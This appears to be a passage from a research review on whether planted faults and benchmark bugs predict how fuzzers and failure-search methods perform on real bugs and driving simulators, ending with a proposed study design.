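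Biagiola and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They replaced the distance calculations with a running count of short character sequences, which is much faster to update. They first tested the method on a small palindrome checker with one planted fault, which they could make as rare as they liked. When the fault was rare, their method was 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely as random testing to expose it. They then tested six real web applications, where the method covered on average four times as many unique targets as random testing. The advantage on the small program therefore carried over to real software, but the second experiment counted the parts of each application that the tests exercised, not the failures they found. In both experiments, the developers were evaluating their own method.

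Arcuri and Briand's evidence has a weakness too, since mutants are also planted faults. In *Testing insights*, a reply to their paper, Meyer (2011) argues that deliberate changes such as swapping a plus for a minus don't resemble the errors in reasoning that cause interesting faults. He says he will disbelieve any finding about testing based on artificial faults until he sees evidence that they are realistic, but says he knows of no good studies on the question. His group had tested a version of adaptive random testing on real, delivered software. It needed fewer tests than random testing in most cases but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. Real faults therefore gave the same mixed result, since the better method depended on whether one counted tests or time.

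A decade later, it was still unclear whether mutants are representative of real bugs, according to Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022). They used real bugs instead in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*.

### Artificial and natural bugs in fuzzing

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) made a large comparison of artificial and natural bugs using fuzzers, which are programs that look for inputs that crash the software under test. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 target programs for a total of 733,000 processor-hours. Most of the artificial bugs came from LAVA, a bug-injection tool that three of the five researchers had helped to create. Three of the target programs were also known to contain at least 50 natural bugs between them, so the two kinds of bug can be compared directly.

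Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, describe a benchmark that reintroduces real, previously fixed bugs into current versions of programs. In their latest test, they ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on each of nine programs.

| Type of bug | Study | Known bugs | Found by any fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, in three programs | Bundt and colleagues | 204 | 155 (76%) |
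| Natural, in the same three programs | Bundt and colleagues | At least 50 | 0 |
| Real, fixed and then reinserted | Hazimeh and colleagues | 127 | 43 (34%) |

The tests in the third row used different programs and much less computing time, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. A team that used recall on the artificial bugs to predict recall on the natural ones would have expected the fuzzers to find about 38 of the 50.

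Part of that gap came from the setup. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory-error detector that Bundt and colleagues hadn't switched on. The 17 they could check in one program required command-line options that the experiment didn't use, so no fuzzer could have triggered those bugs. Improved fuzzers in a later experiment found three of the four natural bugs in another program, but only occasionally.

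The rest of the gap seems to come from where the bugs were. LAVA runs a program on a working input and places bugs along the program's path, so each bug is reachable. As a result, 172 of the 204 artificial bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two natural bugs that Bundt and colleagues examined by hand lay at least two functions beyond such code. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, says that injected bugs are often shallow and that experts generally no longer recommend them for evaluations.

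A team that plants failures in a simulator can avoid this bias by choosing trigger conditions anywhere in the parameter space, including places not covered by earlier searches. But the team still has to guess where natural failures are likely to be, and it may favor conditions that are easy to think of.

The natural bugs were also hard to find because at least one of the programs had been fuzzed for years, and developers had presumably fixed the easy ones. Autonomous systems probably go through a similar process. In the first tests of a new system, natural failures may be common and easier to find than the planted ones. After several rounds of testing and repair, the remaining failures are those that earlier searches missed, and the same planted score would overestimate recall on them. The relationship between planted and natural recall may therefore change over a single system's life.

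The fuzzing results give some support to using artificial bugs to detect gross defects in a fuzzer. The fuzzer Angora failed to generate any new inputs on four of the programs, a failure that would matter on any target. But artificial bugs can also suggest a defect that matters much less elsewhere. In one set of experiments, AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found only 15 of 861 artificial bugs, but it found 655 when given a list of constants extracted from each program. Many of LAVA's bugs trigger only when part of the input matches a specific number, and the list supplied those numbers. Natural bugs usually don't depend so directly on a single value, so AFL's low score was partly due to how LAVA plants bugs.

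Bundt and colleagues can't say whether artificial bugs predict the ranking of fuzzers on natural ones. Every fuzzer found none, so they all tied.

### How well do real bugs predict other real bugs?

When artificial faults predict rankings poorly, their being artificial may not be the reason, because real faults can also predict rankings poorly. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers by the number of real bugs they found in each half, and compared the two rankings. With nine fuzzers on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking platform, the average agreement was weak, which they define as a correlation between 0.10 and 0.39. With eight fuzzers on Magma, it was moderate, between 0.40 and 0.69. Each fuzzer had run 20 times on each program for 23 hours, so the disagreement wasn't simply a result of too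 little testing.

Bugs are rare, so a ranking of fuzzers by bugs found depends heavily on which programs are in the set. Rankings by code coverage, which is how much of the program a fuzzer's inputs run, were much more stable. On FuzzBench, the coverage ranking on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than the first half's bug ranking did.

The best argument for using planted regions to rank search methods is probably that a planted suite can have hundreds of them, so its ranking will contain little noise. A simulator may have only three or four natural failure regions, too few for a stable ranking. Even if planted regions are somewhat unrealistic, they could predict a method's rank on a new simulator better than a handful of natural regions from another simulator, though no one has tested this.

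Across ten fuzzers and 24 programs, Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found. But when they ranked the fuzzers by each measure, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours. Planted recall and simulator recall might likewise both rise as searches get more runs, so a strong correlation between them wouldn't show that the search with the best planted recall also has the best simulator recall.

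A fuzzer's rank also depends on properties of the test programs, such as their size. *Fuzzing* (2022) ordered programs from smallest to largest and found that moving ten places toward the largest improved AFL++'s rank among the fuzzers by about one and worsened LibFuzzer's by about one. Similar measurements for failure searches could show which properties, such as the number of parameters or the size of the failure regions, a planted suite needs to share with a simulator.

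The fuzzing results don't transfer directly, because fuzzers run millions of tests on strings of bytes, while a failure search may run a few hundred tests on a few numbers. But a simulator with few failure regions would also produce noisy rankings, whatever the search method.

### Simulators that disagree

Recall on a simulator is only a substitute for recall in the real world, and simulators often disagree about which tests fail. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity, to test a neural network that keeps a car in its lane. Ten numbers defined each road, and a test failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity.

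The researchers ran six-hour searches on single simulators and on pairs of simulators. The paired searches favoured roads on which both simulators gave similar results. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator the search hadn't used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time.

On average, 47% of failures from single-simulator searches passed this check, compared with 70% of failures from paired searches. The comparison favours paired searches because their failures had to recur in only one other simulator, while failures from single-simulator searches had to recur in two. If the two confirmations were independent, about 69% of the single-simulator failures would recur in any one other simulator, so the easier rule for pairs could explain nearly the whole gap.

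The average for the pairs also depends heavily on one pair. Of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey together, 99% also occurred in Udacity, while the confirmation rates for the other two pairs averaged only about 55%. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steered less sharply in Udacity, which may have made it fail on difficult roads whatever the network did. If so, the 99% rate partly reflects how easily the car fails in Udacity and is weaker evidence that the failures are real.

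These figures count individual failures, so they don't show how many failure regions the simulators share. If two simulators place the edge of the same region slightly differently, they will disagree about tests near the edge but agree on the number of regions. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and the predicted disagreements lay between the failing and passing parts of their map of roads, which fits this explanation. But they also found what may be a whole region in only one simulator. When a short stretch of road led into a left turn, the car sometimes cut into the left lane in BeamNG but stayed in its lane in Donkey.

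Failure regions missing from a simulator would limit how useful even perfect recall can be. Suppose a simulator and a more accurate one each have ten failure regions but share only six. A search that finds every region in the first will have found 60% of those in the second, plus four that don't exist there. A planted benchmark can't detect this problem because the fault is in the simulator, not the search.

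### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would score the same methods on planted suites and on simulators whose failure regions are known. The simulators would need few enough parameters to map with a grid, like the parking system, which has three, or the runway detector, which has two. The team would group the failing grid points into regions by a rule fixed in advance. Ten such systems would be much better than one, because a single system with three failure regions gives a very noisy ranking of the methods.

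For each simulator, the team could build three planted suites:

- **A blind suite** uses only what a tester would know before searching, such as the number of parameters, the type of output and the failure rate in a few pilot runs.
- **A shape suite** copies the regions from the grid but uses a simple, smooth function everywhere else.
- **A full-response suite** also copies how the safety margin changes between the regions, including any flat areas, jumps and random variation.

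If the full-response suite predicted recall and the shape suite didn't, that would confirm that copying the shape isn't enough. The blind suite matters most in practice. A tester who already has a map of the simulator's failures doesn't need to predict what a search will find there, so the other two suites mainly help explain why the blind one works or fails.

The study would also need many methods. With eight, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study with eight methods would reach that threshold only about 30% of the time. With 20 methods, the threshold drops to about 0.45, and the chance of reaching it rises to about 80%. The methods should be of different kinds, since 20 variants of AK-MCS would probably share weaknesses. They should include random testing and at least one deliberately bad search,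 such as one that only refines the first boundary it finds.

The team would give every method the same number of simulator runs and fix its settings beforehand on other problems. Testing 20 methods with 20 repeats of 500 runs each would take 200,000 runs per simulator, or about 23 days at ten seconds per run. If the searches may choose only values on the grid, the team can look up each result instead of running the simulator again. For systems with random outcomes, it would need to store several results for each grid point.

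The team should then analyse the three kinds of prediction separately. For the number of regions, it would compare each method's recall on the planted suite with its recall on the simulators, and check whether the planted score predicts simulator recall better than the formula for random testing does. For gross defects, it could flag every method that finds fewer planted regions than random testing, then count how many of them also do worse than random testing on the simulators. It would need the same count for the unflagged methods, because the flag is useful only if flagged methods do worse than random testing more often than unflagged ones.

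For rankings, the team should first measure how well the simulators predict each other by splitting them into two halves, as Madadi and colleagues did with programs. If the halves correlate at only 0.3, the Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 2 × 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.46 for the full set. Even a planted suite that ranked the methods perfectly would have an expected correlation of about √0.46 ≈ 0.68 with the simulator ranking, which is below the threshold for eight methods. Without this check, the team might blame the planted suite for noise from the simulators.

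The same grids could show how quickly the prediction weakens as parameters are added. The team could map a system with two parameters varying and the rest fixed, then let a third and a fourth vary, repeating the comparison each time. A system with hundreds of inputs can't be mapped on a grid, so any conclusion about one would have to be extrapolated from that trend. If the same system has a second simulator, mapping it on the same grid would show how many failure regions the two share. The ensemble study couldn't show this because it used a sample of individual failures.
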